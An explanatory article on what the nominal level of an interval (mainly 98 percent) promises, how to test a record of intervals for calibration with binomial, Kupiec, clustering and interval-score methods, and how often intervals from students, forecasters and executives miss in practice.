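# How often confidence intervals should miss, and what an extreme case shows

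## What a 98 percent interval promises

Forecasts and measurements often come as a range with a percentage attached, because a single figure doesn't show how far off it may be. Statisticians call the range an interval and the percentage its nominal level, which is the share of such intervals that should contain the true value. The share that actually do is called coverage, and an interval that doesn't contain the true value is a miss. Intervals with a nominal level of 98 percent should therefore miss 2 times in 100, and much of the trouble people have in judging them comes from forgetting to expect those misses.

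Suppose a forecaster gives 159 to 191 centimetres as a 98 percent interval for the height of a man picked at random from some country. The man measures 193. Someone may have misread the tape or typed a wrong digit, which would be a data error. The forecaster may have been wrong about how heights vary, which would be a model error. Or nothing went wrong, and he is one of the two men in a hundred whose heights fall outside the interval. We can't tell from the miss alone which explanation is right, because the forecaster allowed for some misses.

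### Where the 2 percent comes from

The population is the men of the country, and the distribution of their heights gives the share of them at each height. A quantile is the value below which a chosen share of a distribution lies, so 1 percent of the men are shorter than the 1st percentile and 99 percent are shorter than the 99th. A central 98 percent interval runs from the 1st percentile to the 99th. A man picked at random has a probability of 0.01 of falling below it and the same probability of falling above it. He cannot do both, so the probabilities add, and he falls outside the interval with probability 0.02.

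The forecaster needs the shape of the distribution to turn percentiles into centimetres. Heights roughly follow the normal curve, a symmetric bell shape fully determined by its mean and its standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the mean. With a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the 1st and 99th percentiles lie 2.326 standard deviations below and above the mean, at 158.7 cm and 191.3 cm.

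The 2 percent miss rate depends only on having the right percentiles, whether or not the distribution is bell-shaped. If the forecaster wrongly took the standard deviation to be 6, the interval would shrink to 161 to 189 centimetres and would miss 4.6 percent of the time. A man of 193 centimetres falls outside both intervals, so he is poor evidence of which one the forecaster should have used.

If you rank all 8 billion people on one measured characteristic, 80 million of them fall below the 1st percentile and another 80 million above the 99th. Someone who predicts that each person lies between those percentiles will be wrong about 160 million people and right about the other 7.84 billion. The errors don't make the prediction faulty, because it was only supposed to be right for 98 percent of people.

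Most misses are also narrow. The column *Right or Wrong, Our Confidence Intervals* shows that in large samples, when a 95 percent interval for a mean misses, it does so by an average of about 19 percent of its margin of error, the distance from its centre to either end. The same formula gives about 15 percent for a 98 percent interval. That figure applies to individual men's heights only because they are close to normally distributed. The average miss is then 2.4 centimetres beyond the end of the interval, compared with 1.7 centimetres for the man who is 193 centimetres tall.

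### Four intervals from one sample

This forecaster knew the whole distribution, but usually we have only a sample. Suppose 25 randomly chosen men have an average height of 175 centimetres, and the standard deviation of 7 is treated as known to keep the arithmetic short. Averages of 25 men vary less than individual heights, with a standard deviation of 7/√25, or 1.4 centimetres. We can calculate four different ranges from this one sample, and readers regularly confuse them.

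| Interval | Target | Range in centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| 98 percent confidence interval | The mean height of all the men, a fixed unknown number | 171.7 to 178.3 |
| 98 percent prediction interval | The height of one further man | 158.4 to 191.6 |
| 98 percent credible interval | The mean height, given the sample and a prior belief | 173.3 to 178.7 |
| Tolerance interval | The heights of at least 98 percent of the men, with 95 percent confidence | 157.6 to 192.4 |

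The 98 percent confidence interval is the average plus or minus 2.326 times 1.4. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives the usual definition, which is that a range computed from freshly drawn data contains the true value with at least the stated probability, whatever that value is. The probability comes from the random draw of the data, since the true mean is fixed.

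A prediction interval must allow for both the uncertainty in the mean and the difference between the next man's height and the mean, so its standard deviation is √(7² + 1.4²), or 7.14. More data will shrink the confidence interval towards a single point, but the prediction interval will shrink only towards the range containing the central 98 percent of the population, because individual heights vary.

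To compute a credible interval, a statistician describes the unknown mean by a probability distribution, called the prior, before looking at the sample. Suppose earlier surveys suggest a prior centred on 178 with a standard deviation of 2. Combining the prior with the sample by Bayes' rule, which weights each by its precision, raises the interval's centre to 176. Given that prior and that sample, the mean has a 98 percent probability of lying between 173.3 and 178.7.

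A tolerance interval has two percentages, one for the share of the population it should contain and one for the confidence that it does. Engineers use these intervals for parts. Quality Digest describes a requirement of 95 percent confidence that 99 percent of a kind of tubing would withstand 3 pounds of force. The data gave a lower bound of 10.7 pounds, so the tubing passed easily.

Reading a confidence interval as a prediction interval is a serious mistake. If the true mean is 175 centimetres, only about 36 percent of the men are between 171.7 and 178.3 centimetres tall, so as a forecast for individuals the range would miss nearly two times in three. A subtler version of the error is to expect about 95 percent of future sample means to fall inside the first sample's 95 percent interval. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) report this belief among researchers in *Inferences of p-values,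 statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies. The right figure is about 83.4 percent, because the first sample's mean also differs from the true mean. For a 98 percent interval and a second sample of the same size, it is about 90 percent.

### Whether the level applies to one computed interval

Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced confidence intervals in 1934, held that the 98 percent describes the method. Before anyone draws the sample, the ends of the interval depend on chance, and the probability that they will enclose the mean is 0.98. Afterwards the ends are fixed at 171.7 and 178.3, and the mean either lies between them or does not. The University of Texas guide to common statistical mistakes explains that a 95 percent procedure works for 95 percent of samples, but nobody can tell whether a particular sample is one of them. Neyman advised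 stating that the interval contains the value and accepting being wrong at the known rate.

Few people read intervals this way. Lytsy and colleagues describe a survey in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95 percent interval, all of them false by Neyman's standard. About 2 percent rejected all six, and experience made no difference. One statement was that the true mean lies in the computed range with 95 percent probability. That reading is the one in dispute, so the survey counts some defensible opinions as errors. Miller and Ulrich objected that respondents may have understood the statements in a correct sense. In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) granted that the critics' readings were correct but called them trivial restatements of the definition, with no bearing on where the value lies.

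The best argument on Neyman's side is an example in which the probability reading plainly fails. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) describes a lost submarine 10 metres long, with a rescue hatch at its exact middle. Two bubbles rise independently from random points along the hull. The stretch between them is a 50 percent confidence interval for the hatch's position, because the bubbles are equally likely to come from the same side of the hatch or from opposite sides. If the bubbles surface 9 metres apart, they must have come from opposite sides, so the interval is certain to contain the hatch. If they surface half a metre apart, the chance is about 5 percent. For any gap d up to 5 metres, it is d/(10 − d). The interval contains the hatch 50 percent of the time averaged over all gaps, but anyone who still quotes 50 percent after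 seeing the gap is ignoring what it shows about the chance in that case.

Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, thinks a single interval can still have a probability, and treats the confidence level as a forecast of whether the interval contains its target. The argument uses proper scoring rules, penalties that a forecaster minimises on average only by stating the true probability. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the interval contains the target and 0 if it doesn't. In the submarine case, the average penalty is 0.50 for always declaring that the interval contains the target, 0.25 for forecasting 50 percent, and about 0.12 for a forecast that uses the gap between the bubbles. At a level of 98 percent, the first two penalties would be 0.0200 and 0.0196, so by this measure Neyman's flat assertion does almost no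 harm. Under a logarithmic score, to which Lee's argument also applies, a forecaster who claimed certainty would receive an infinite penalty at the first miss.

Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, adds a medical comparison. A patient who tests positive for flu either has it or does not, but her doctor can reasonably assign an 81 percent probability that she has it if the test detects 75 percent of cases and clears 98 percent of healthy people, and 10 percent of patients have flu. The comparison shows that an event can be settled and still have a useful probability for someone who has not seen the result. But that probability depends on the doctor knowing how common flu is, and a statistician estimating a mean seldom knows how often means of various sizes occur.

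Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, ask when the confidence level would be a safe price for a bet on one observed interval. Their example has two draws from three neighbouring whole numbers, all equally likely, with the middle one unknown. The range from the smaller draw to the larger contains the middle number with probability 7/9, or 78 percent. But if the draws are 3 and 5, the middle number must be 4, so the range is certain to contain it. Anyone who sold that bet at 78 cents on the dollar would lose money to a buyer who had noticed this and could resell it for a dollar to others who had noticed too. The price is safe only when no visible feature of the data shifts the coverage in a consistent direction. Pawitan and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, there is no such feature if the confidence uses all the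 information in the data.

The height example passes this test. With normal heights and a known standard deviation, the sample average contains all the information the data provide about the mean, so it is reasonable to be 98 percent confident that the mean lies between 171.7 and 178.3. The case is less clear when the standard deviation has to be estimated from the same sample, because, as Morey and colleagues point out, the standard interval is then more likely to contain the mean when it is wide.

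The Bayesian reading avoids the difficulty by conditioning on the data from the start, and it answers the question most people have. Arthur Bowley asked for such an answer when Neyman first presented the theory, and wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". But the Bayesian reading requires a prior, and Owen (2025) remarks in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* that a credible interval is calibrated only for people who share that prior. Credible intervals also do not generally have their stated coverage in Neyman's sense, though Haußmann and colleagues note that they come to coincide with confidence intervals when there is plenty of data and the model is correct.

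In practice the camps disagree less than their language suggests. A Bayesian who started with every location equally likely and then saw two bubbles half a metre apart would also give the interval between them a 5 percent chance of containing the true location. The nominal level is a sensible default for a single interval until someone knows a fact about the case that changes the odds. One such fact is that the interval concerns a person already known to be extreme, which matters a great deal for coverage in subgroups.

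### Why an interval should sometimes miss, and why that is not enough

Calibration is the agreement between stated levels and observed frequencies over many cases. Pawitan and colleagues show that the level can be a long-run frequency across different populations and experiments, so one record may include intervals for heights, rainfall and election results. Prediction intervals are easier to check than confidence intervals because the outcome eventually becomes known, while the true value behind a confidence interval, as Owen observes, generally does not.

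Intervals can be miscalibrated by missing too rarely as well as too often. A forecaster who gives every man's height as between 50 and 300 centimetres, and calls this a 98 percent interval, will never miss, so the correct level is 100 percent. In a thousand independent forecasts at a true 98 percent, about 20 should miss, and the chance that none will is roughly two in a billion. The formal definition of a confidence interval requires only that it contain the true value with *at least* the stated probability, so an interval that never misses is valid but cautious. Someone who takes the 98 percent literally when setting a safety margin or pricing an insurance policy will still be misled about the risk.

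Exact coverage does not make an interval useful either. Morey and colleagues describe a deliberately silly procedure that gives the whole ocean half the time and a single exact point the other half. It has 50 percent coverage but would not help rescuers. A perfectly calibrated 98 percent version would answer "any height" on 98 days out of 100, chosen at random, and give an impossible range on the other two.

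Such intervals lack sharpness, which means narrowness. The range from 158.7 to 191.3 is calibrated for men picked at random, but a forecaster who also knows each man's father's height can give a narrower one. If the heights of fathers and sons have a correlation of 0.5, the remaining standard deviation falls from 7 to about 6.1 centimetres, and the interval extends 14.1 centimetres either side of its centre instead of 16.3. Both forecasters will miss 2 percent of the time, but the second gives more information about each man's height.

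This gives a workable rule for prediction intervals, which Owen states: among well-calibrated ones, prefer the shorter. With very little data, the rule may leave no useful interval. Suppose a statistician has measured only two men, at 170 and 180 centimetres, and does not know the standard deviation. By Owen's figures, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the mean of a normal population is 12.71 times as wide as the gap between the two heights, or 127 centimetres. At 98 percent it would be 318 centimetres wide and run from 16 to 334. One popular computer method for approximate intervals, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, returns just 170 to 180 at a nominal 95 percent. The range between two observations contains the middle of a symmetric distribution only half the time, even though this narrower interval looks far more informative. Most choices between methods are less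 extreme, and for those Owen finds no accepted rule for how much extra width to allow in order to reduce undercoverage by one percentage point.

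## Testing a record of intervals against its stated level

To check a nominal level, we need a record of forecasts with known outcomes, and we need to set the rules before anyone sees those outcomes. The forecaster writes down every interval and defines exactly what will count as the outcome. The checker decides which forecasts belong to the record and how many there will be. At 98 percent, misses are so few that reclassifying one can change the verdict. Suppose three men in a record of 50 fall outside their intervals, and the checker excludes one because he was wearing shoes. If nobody checks whether the 47 men inside their intervals were also wearing shoes, the exclusion makes a suspicious record look ordinary for no good reason.

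### Counting the misses

If the forecasts are independent and each has a 2 percent chance of missing, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k misses in n forecasts is the number of ways to choose which k miss, multiplied by 0.02^k × 0.98^(n−k). For 50 forecasts, the expected number of misses is 50 × 0.02 = 1. The probability of no misses is 0.98^50, or 36 percent. The probability is 37 percent for one miss, 19 percent for two, and 7.8 percent for three or more.

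| Misses in 50 forecasts | Probability if the true miss rate is 2 percent | Probability if it is 6 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 63.6% | 95.5% |
| 2 or more | 26.4% | 81.0% |
| 3 or more | 7.8% | 58.4% |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 35.3% |

A checker who rejects the stated level at three misses will wrongly reject 7.8 percent of calibrated forecasters and pass 42 percent of those who miss three times as often as they should. Waiting for a fourth miss cuts the false rejections to 1.8 percent but raises the share of bad forecasters who pass to nearly two in three.

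The 7.8 percent is calculated by assuming that the forecaster is calibrated, so it can't be the probability that a forecaster with three misses is calibrated. Exactly three misses are about four times as likely at a true miss rate of 6 percent as at 2 percent, so this record should multiply the prior odds of 6 percent against 2 percent by about four. A record with no misses is eight times as likely at 2 percent as at 6. Neither record is enough to estimate the true miss rate precisely. For three misses in 50, the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 16.5 percent.

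Longer records make miscalibration easier to detect. In 250 forecasts with a stated miss rate of 2 percent, we expect five misses, and a calibrated forecaster has ten or more only 3 percent of the time. A forecaster with a true miss rate of 6 percent has ten or more 94 percent of the time, but one with a true rate of 4 percent, still double the stated rate, does so only 55 percent of the time.

A record with no misses must also be long to be good evidence of a low miss rate. To reject a miss rate of 2 percent or more, with at most a 5 percent risk of doing so wrongly, we need 149 forecasts without a miss. At a 2 percent miss rate, the probability of no misses in n forecasts is 0.98^n, which is 5.03 percent for 148 forecasts and first falls below 5 percent at 149.

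Bank regulators face these limits when they test value at risk, a forecast of the daily loss that a bank should exceed on only 1 percent of days. Supervisors count how often the bank exceeds it in 250 days. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* shows why no single cut-off works. Rejecting models with five or more misses would reject 10.8 percent of accurate models but pass 43.9 percent of models that miss on 2 percent of days. The Committee therefore uses three zones, and a model with up to four misses is in the green zone. Five to nine misses put it in the amber zone, where the bank's capital requirement rises and the supervisor asks for more information about the model. Ten or more put it in the red zone, which an accurate model would reach about three times in 10,000.

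### Kupiec's test

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, put the comparison of counts into a standard form that risk managers still use. It asks how much better the observed miss rate explains the record than the stated one does. For k misses in n forecasts with a stated miss rate p, the statistic is

2 × [k ln(k / np) + (n − k) ln((n − k) / n(1 − p))].

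The test statistic is zero when the observed miss rate equals the stated rate and grows as they move apart in either direction. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that the derivation assumes independent misses, and that in long records the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A calibrated forecaster's statistic should then exceed 3.84 about 5 percent of the time. For 50 intervals at a stated level of 98 percent, a forecaster with three misses passes with a statistic of 2.67, while one with four fails with 5.28.

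The approximation is poor when we expect only one or two misses. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, notes that the formula requires the logarithm of zero if there are no misses. Setting the term containing it to zero, its limiting value, avoids this, but for 98 percent intervals the statistic then passes 3.84 after 96 forecasts without a miss. A calibrated forecaster has a 14 percent chance of such a run, nearly three times the test's stated 5 percent risk of a false rejection. The exact binomial probabilities, which any spreadsheet can calculate, are safer for these intervals.

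Kupiec's test is also limited by the small number of misses. Campbell cites Kupiec's figures for a bank that says its losses will exceed a given amount on 1 percent of days, when they actually exceed it on 3 percent. With one year of daily data, the test detects the discrepancy only 65 percent of the time. With two years, it does so about 90 percent of the time, but the supervisor must wait another year for the result.

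### Which side, and how far

A central 98 percent interval should miss equally often at both ends, so the checker should look at the direction of the misses as well as their number. A forecaster who centres the interval for men's heights on 178 centimetres instead of 175 can still miss exactly 2 percent of the time by widening it to run from 160.4 to 195.6, but about eleven of every twelve misses will be men shorter than 160.4 centimetres. This is hard to see with few misses, because even when the interval is centred correctly, five misses will all fall on the same side one time in 16, and six will one time in 32.

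How far the misses lie from the centre of the interval also matters. If heights are normally distributed and the forecaster has the right standard deviation, about one miss in seven should lie more than three standard deviations from the centre, and only about one in 300 more than four. Several misses beyond four standard deviations in a short record would be alarming even if the total number of misses were acceptable.

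Haußmann and colleagues describe a check that uses every forecast, not only the misses. It divides each error by the standard deviation the forecaster quoted, which gives a ratio physicists call a pull. If the errors are normal and the uncertainty is stated correctly, the pulls should have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If a forecaster's quoted standard deviations are 19 percent too small, their 98 percent intervals will miss 6 percent of the time instead of 2. In a record of 50 forecasts, a test on the squared pulls detects this about 71 percent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Flagging records with three or more misses detects it 58 percent of the time, with a higher false-alarm rate.

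The extra power comes from assuming a normal distribution. Haußmann and colleagues point out that a few very large pulls may mean that the forecaster correctly predicted a non-normal distribution.

### Misses that arrive together

The binomial calculation assumes that forecasts are independent, but real forecasts often aren't. Suppose 50 temperature forecasts cover ten days in five neighbouring towns, and the weather is so similar that all five towns miss together or not at all. The expected number of misses is still one, but the chance of three or more rises from 7.8 to 18.3 percent, because a single bad day produces five. Good records also become less informative. A calibrated forecaster has a 55 percent chance of making 150 such forecasts without a miss, since they amount to only 30 separate trials.

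The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of deaths and hospital admissions from many research groups, asked for 98 percent intervals for the whole United States and for individual states. One wave of infection could push many of those outcomes outside their intervals at once. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, note that the usual test for comparing two forecasters has no widely accepted extension to forecasts that depend on each other across places. Where groups of forecasts plainly share a cause, a crude remedy is to count groups instead of individual forecasts. For example, the checker can count the days with any miss, though the expected number of such days has to allow for several towns being able to miss separately.

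Misses can also cluster in time. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most earlier work checked only average coverage, even when the variability of the outcome was plainly changing. If a bank never updates its intervals, they will miss too rarely in calm markets and too often in turbulent ones, so average coverage over a year may still look right.

Christoffersen's test compares the miss rate of forecasts that follow a miss with that of forecasts that follow a success. If the misses are independent, the two rates should differ only by chance. A record of 250 daily forecasts at 98 percent might contain five misses, all on consecutive days in the middle. Kupiec's statistic would be zero, because five is exactly the expected number of misses. But four of the five forecasts that followed a miss also missed, compared with one of the 244 that followed a success.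 Christoffersen's likelihood-ratio statistic is therefore 31, far above the critical value of 3.84. If only two of the five misses had been on adjacent days, it would have been 3.2, too low to reject independence.

A bank with four misses on consecutive days would still be in the Basel scheme's green zone, though Campbell thinks such a run may be a worse sign than a larger number of scattered misses. A clustering test finds only the pattern it is designed to detect. If a miss makes another more likely a week later but not the next day, comparing adjacent days will not reveal it. Christoffersen and Pelletier later proposed a test based on the time between misses. In one setting reported by Campbell, it detected a faulty model 46 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the adjacent-day test.

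A checker who suspects a particular fault should test for that fault rather than test the count and the clustering of misses together. Campbell gives an example of a model with the right overall miss rate, 5 percent, but a 20 percent chance of a miss after a miss. Over one year, the clustering test alone detected the fault 56 percent of the time and the joint test 50 percent, because the joint test used part of its power to check the count, which was correct. Panopoulou compared such tests on financial risk forecasts, also found the separate ones more reliable, and preferred two years of data to one.

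### Recipes for safety-critical systems

Forecasters often give intervals at several levels, and testing each level separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of ten independent tests has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting the stated level, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, points out that coverage tests on the same forecasts overlap, which lowers this figure somewhat but leaves it far above 5 percent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, so each of the ten would run at 0.5 percent. A similar problem arises when someone examines many metrics.

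Valentin's recipes are meant for systems such as robots and aircraft, where an engineer needs a pass-or-fail result. One of them replaces the separate tests with a single test. Each forecast is given the level of the narrowest central interval that contains the outcome. An outcome at the exact centre gets 0, and one at either end of the 98 percent interval gets 0.98. If the forecaster is calibrated, half of these values should lie below 0.50, for example, and nine tenths below 0.90. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed shares and the ideal ones. With 365 forecasts and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it allows a gap of about 7.1 percentage points.

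Valentin argues that this test has more power than a set of Bonferroni-corrected ones, which is right for errors in the middle of the distribution, but it is a weak check on 98 percent intervals. Even the one-sided version, which allows a gap of 6.4 points, would pass a year of daily forecasts with up to 30 misses at that level, when we expect about seven. Someone who cares about the 98 percent level should keep the binomial test for it.

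Two of Valentin's changes concern what should count as failure. The first is a one-sided test, which rejects a forecaster for too many misses but never for too few, because in many safety uses intervals that are too wide only make the system cautious. The second is a tolerance, which the engineer sets in advance, typically between 1 and 5 percentage points of coverage. Without it, a test on a long enough record would reject a forecaster for any imperfection, however harmless. The tolerance needs more care at high levels, since 2 points hardly matter for a 50 percent interval but let the miss rate of a 98 percent interval double from 2 to 4 percent.

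Valentin applied several of the tests to one year of next-day temperature forecasts. The forecasts failed a two-sided test of the whole distribution because their centres were slightly biased. They passed the one-sided test, which barely detects such a bias. They failed separate tests at 18 levels with the Bonferroni correction, but passed with a tolerance of 2 points. These results do not contradict each other, but a report that a forecaster "passed a calibration test" means little unless it names the test.

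An ordinary test requires a fixed number of forecasts, and repeating it after every outcome makes a false rejection more likely. For people who want to check as they go, Valentin uses a running score called an e-value, which starts at 1 and changes with each forecast. Suppose the stated miss rate is 2 percent and the rate we worry about is 6 percent. Each miss multiplies the score by 0.06/0.02, or 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96. The checker rejects the stated rate when the score passes 20. This happens after three misses if they come within the first ten forecasts, or four if they come within the first 37. A calibrated forecaster has at most a 5 percent chance of being rejected, however long the checker watches.

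This method also works for forecasts made in sequence, so long as a calibrated forecaster's next interval has the right chance of missing given everything that came before. But it can be slow. In Valentin's simulations of a robot whose tracking software ignored a steady drift, the method raised an alarm within 500 steps in 3 of 20 runs, and in 9 of 20 when the drift was twice as strong. The checker must also choose the alternative miss rate beforehand, and a poor choice delays detection.

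### Scoring width and misses together

All these tests would pass some useless intervals, and the one-sided ones would pass even the forecaster who gives every man's height as between 50 and 300 centimetres. The interval score, often named after the statistician Robert Winkler, who described a version in 1972, charges for width as well as for misses. Bracher and colleagues use the form in which lower is better:

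score = width + (2/α) × distance of the outcome beyond the nearer end.

Here α is the stated miss rate, and the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. At 98 percent, α is 0.02, so each centimetre outside the interval adds as much to the score as 100 centimetres of width. The interval from 159 to 191 centimetres scores 32, its width, for a man of 180 centimetres. For the man of 193, it scores 32 + 100 × 2, or 232.

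The forecaster who says 50 to 300 is never penalized for a miss but scores 250 every time. If heights are normally distributed, the correct interval averages 37.3 over many men, including the penalties. The forecaster who took the standard deviation to be 6 instead of 7 averages 40.0, because the narrower interval adds more in penalties than it removes in width. The forecaster who also knew the height of each man's father averages 32.3.

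The factor of 2/α gives the forecaster a reason to report the interval he believes. Moving the upper end out by one centimetre adds 1 to the score every time, and subtracts about 100 whenever the man is taller than that. The move therefore lowers the average score if more than 1 percent of men lie beyond the end, and raises it if fewer do. The forecaster does best by putting the upper end at what he believes is the 99th percentile and, by the same argument, the lower end at the 1st. This makes the interval score a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

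The heavy penalty makes the score noisy in short records. If one man's height falls 10 centimetres outside his interval, the average over 50 forecasts rises by 20, which is more than half the average score of a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The score has no natural pass mark, since a good average for heights would mean nothing for rainfall, so it works best for comparing forecasters on the same outcomes. Bracher and colleagues suggest separating the score into width, penalties for predicting too high and penalties for predicting too low, which shows why one forecaster beat another. They also advise looking separately at forecasts made for different times ahead, because the longest-range ones can dominate the average.

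The Forecast Hub combined 11 intervals and a central estimate into a weighted interval score. It multiplied each interval's score by α/2, so a miss adds the same penalty per unit of distance at every level, and the width of a 98 percent interval is multiplied by only 0.01. For the heights, a correct 98 percent interval would contribute about one twelfth as much to the total as a correct 50 percent interval. The combined score summarizes a whole forecast reasonably well, but a forecaster could have poor 98 percent intervals and still do well on it.

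## How often stated intervals miss in practice

Researchers usually find that intervals given by people and language models miss more often than they should, often several times as often. Statistical models tend to do better on average but can still do badly in some cases. The excess of misses depends heavily on who gives the interval, what it is about and how the question is worded.

### Students and general-knowledge questions

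The best-known figures come from experiments that Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran with students at Harvard Business School. They circulated the results as a draft in 1969, and Cambridge University Press put it online in 2013 as *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) tabulates the figures in a review of the early research.

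The students had all studied the basics of decision analysis. For each of ten unknown quantities, such as the share of their fellow students who preferred bourbon to Scotch, they gave a median, a 25th and a 75th percentile, and two extremes. One group's extremes were the 1st and 99th percentiles, which bound a 98 percent interval. The true value fell outside 46 percent of the 880 intervals from this group.

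Three other groups gave different extremes. Students who aimed for a 1-in-1,000 chance at each end should have missed 0.2 percent of the time but missed 40 percent. That is close to the 46 percent miss rate for 98 percent intervals, which allowed a chance ten times larger at each end. Students who gave the lowest and highest possible values missed 47 percent of the time, and those who gave "astonishingly" low and high values missed 38 percent. The 43 percent miss rate often quoted for this experiment is the average over all four groups, two of which had no nominal level, rather than the rate for 98 percent intervals.

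If the students' errors were roughly normal, an interval containing 54 percent of the true values extends 0.74 standard deviations on either side of its centre, and one containing 98 percent extends 2.33. The students' intervals therefore needed to be about 3.1 times as wide.

Their middle ranges were also too narrow, but by less. Twice as many true values fell outside the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile as inside it, when the numbers should have been equal, according to a passage from Alpert and Raiffa quoted in the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025). By the same calculation, those ranges needed to be 1.6 times as wide. For a few students, Alpert and Raiffa also fitted a smooth curve to the three middle values and read the extremes off it. This did not reduce the misses, so the problem was not limited to judging 1-in-100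 chances.

Training made people's intervals miss less often. Three further groups answered ten questions, received a long report on their results that urged them to set their extreme values further apart, and then answered ten new questions. Misses fell from 39 to 23 percent in two of the groups combined and from 21 to 9 percent in the third. Later experiments had similar results. Schaefer and Borcherding gave 22 students four sessions with extensive feedback, and misses fell from 39 to 12 percent. Pickhardt and Wallace ran five or six sessions, and 20 to 24 percent of intervals still missed at the end. Trained students therefore do much better than untrained ones, but their 98 percent intervals typically still miss at least four times as often as they should.

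### Whether the questions are to blame

All the students in Alpert and Raiffa's first experiment answered the same ten questions, so their 880 intervals were far from independent. One misleading question could cause dozens of misses, as one bad day caused five in the example of the neighbouring towns. Alpert and Raiffa reported a lot of variation between questions and between people.

Critics can reasonably object that quiz writers tend to pick surprising facts, which fall outside people's intervals. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and note that good calibration is impossible on a test made up of such questions. The objection applies to questions that people wrongly think they can answer, rather than to hard questions in general, because someone who knows nothing about a quantity can give a very wide interval.

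Some evidence suggests that people's intervals miss less often on familiar subjects. Selvidge asked students about proportions within their own group, such as how many of 500 respondents preferred Scotch to bourbon, and only 10 percent of the 98 percent intervals missed. Two of Alpert and Raiffa's ten questions were of this kind, and on those two their students missed 17 percent of the time. Pitz asked for ranges that should contain the true value one time in three. They contained it 23 percent of the time for the populations of countries and 27 percent for the heights of well-known buildings, but 47 percent for the ages of famous people, so people's ranges can even be too wide on a familiar subject.

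Brown asked 31 people to forecast figures such as the consumer price index and gave them years of past data with every question. Their intervals still missed 42 percent of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, using the lowest and highest past values as the interval would have produced no misses. On the other three, the figures had moved steadily in one direction, and any simple method of extending the trend would have come close. The participants had the information they needed, so obscure or deceptive facts cannot explain the misses.

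### Whether the method of asking is to blame

The way researchers ask for an interval affects how often it misses at least as much as the subject does. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards compared several methods using the same 20 quantities, so the choice of questions can't explain the differences. When people named the end points themselves, their 98 percent intervals missed 34 percent of the time. Others were given a value and estimated the probability that the quantity exceeded it, for example the chance that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973. The 98 percent intervals implied by their answers missed only 5 percent of the time.

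A plausible explanation for the difference, from Tversky and Kahneman, is that people who have to name an end point start from their best guess and don't move far enough away from it. When the experimenter supplies a value, people start from that instead.

The groups in this comparison had only seven to nine people each, so the exact figures are shaky. Pitz found a difference in the same direction among 44 students, but Murphy and Winkler found the opposite among nine weather forecasters. The order of the questions can also matter. Selvidge's students missed 8 percent of the time when they gave their middle values first, and 16 percent when they began with the extremes. Asking people to check their ranges can backfire. Hession and McCarthy urged 37 students to check that their middle ranges held half the probability, and most of those who checked made the ranges narrower. Their 98 percent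 intervals missed 47 percent of the time.

A miss rate above 40 percent is typical of untrained people who name end points for general-knowledge questions, and we shouldn't expect it from everyone. But even the lowest rate in the review's experiments, 5 percent, is more than double the stated 2 percent. Nearly all the results show ranges that are too narrow, a tendency psychologists call overprecision.

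### Experts in their own fields

Records from experts' own work are a fairer test than quiz questions, and weather forecasters have the best records. Murphy and Winkler asked forecasters for 75 percent intervals for the next day's highest temperature, so the intervals should have missed 25 percent of the time. They missed 27 percent of the time in an experiment with 132 forecasts and 21 percent in one with 432.

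These people forecast the same few quantities every day and soon learn the outcomes, which probably explains much of their success. But regular practice with quick feedback doesn't guarantee success. Staël von Holstein had 28 participants forecast temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead, and Lichtenstein and colleagues estimate that about 30 percent of outcomes fell outside the 98 percent intervals implied by the participants' answers. The longer horizon may be part of the reason. In a business game that Pickhardt and Wallace ran, players' 98 percent intervals missed 7 percent of the time for events one simulated day away and 32 percent of the time for events three simulated days away.

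Finance executives forecast stock returns, which are much harder to predict. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2010) reports a quarterly survey of American executives, most of them chief financial officers, from June 2001 to March 2011. Respondents gave a low figure that they thought the S&P 500 share index's return over the next year had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. Together, the two figures form an 80 percent interval. Only 36.3 percent of the 13,346 intervals contained the actual return, and even in the calmest quarters the share reached only 59 percent.

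This record is weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Everyone who answered a given survey was forecasting the same return, and the one-year returns forecast in successive quarters overlap, so the study covers only about ten separate years of the stock market. A follow-up study, *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), reports that none of the 280 executives who answered in the first quarter of 2008 gave an interval that contained the next year's return, a fall of 47.2 percent, so a single crash accounts for 280 misses. Usually only 5 to 8 percent of the executives invited replied, and those who did may not have been typical.

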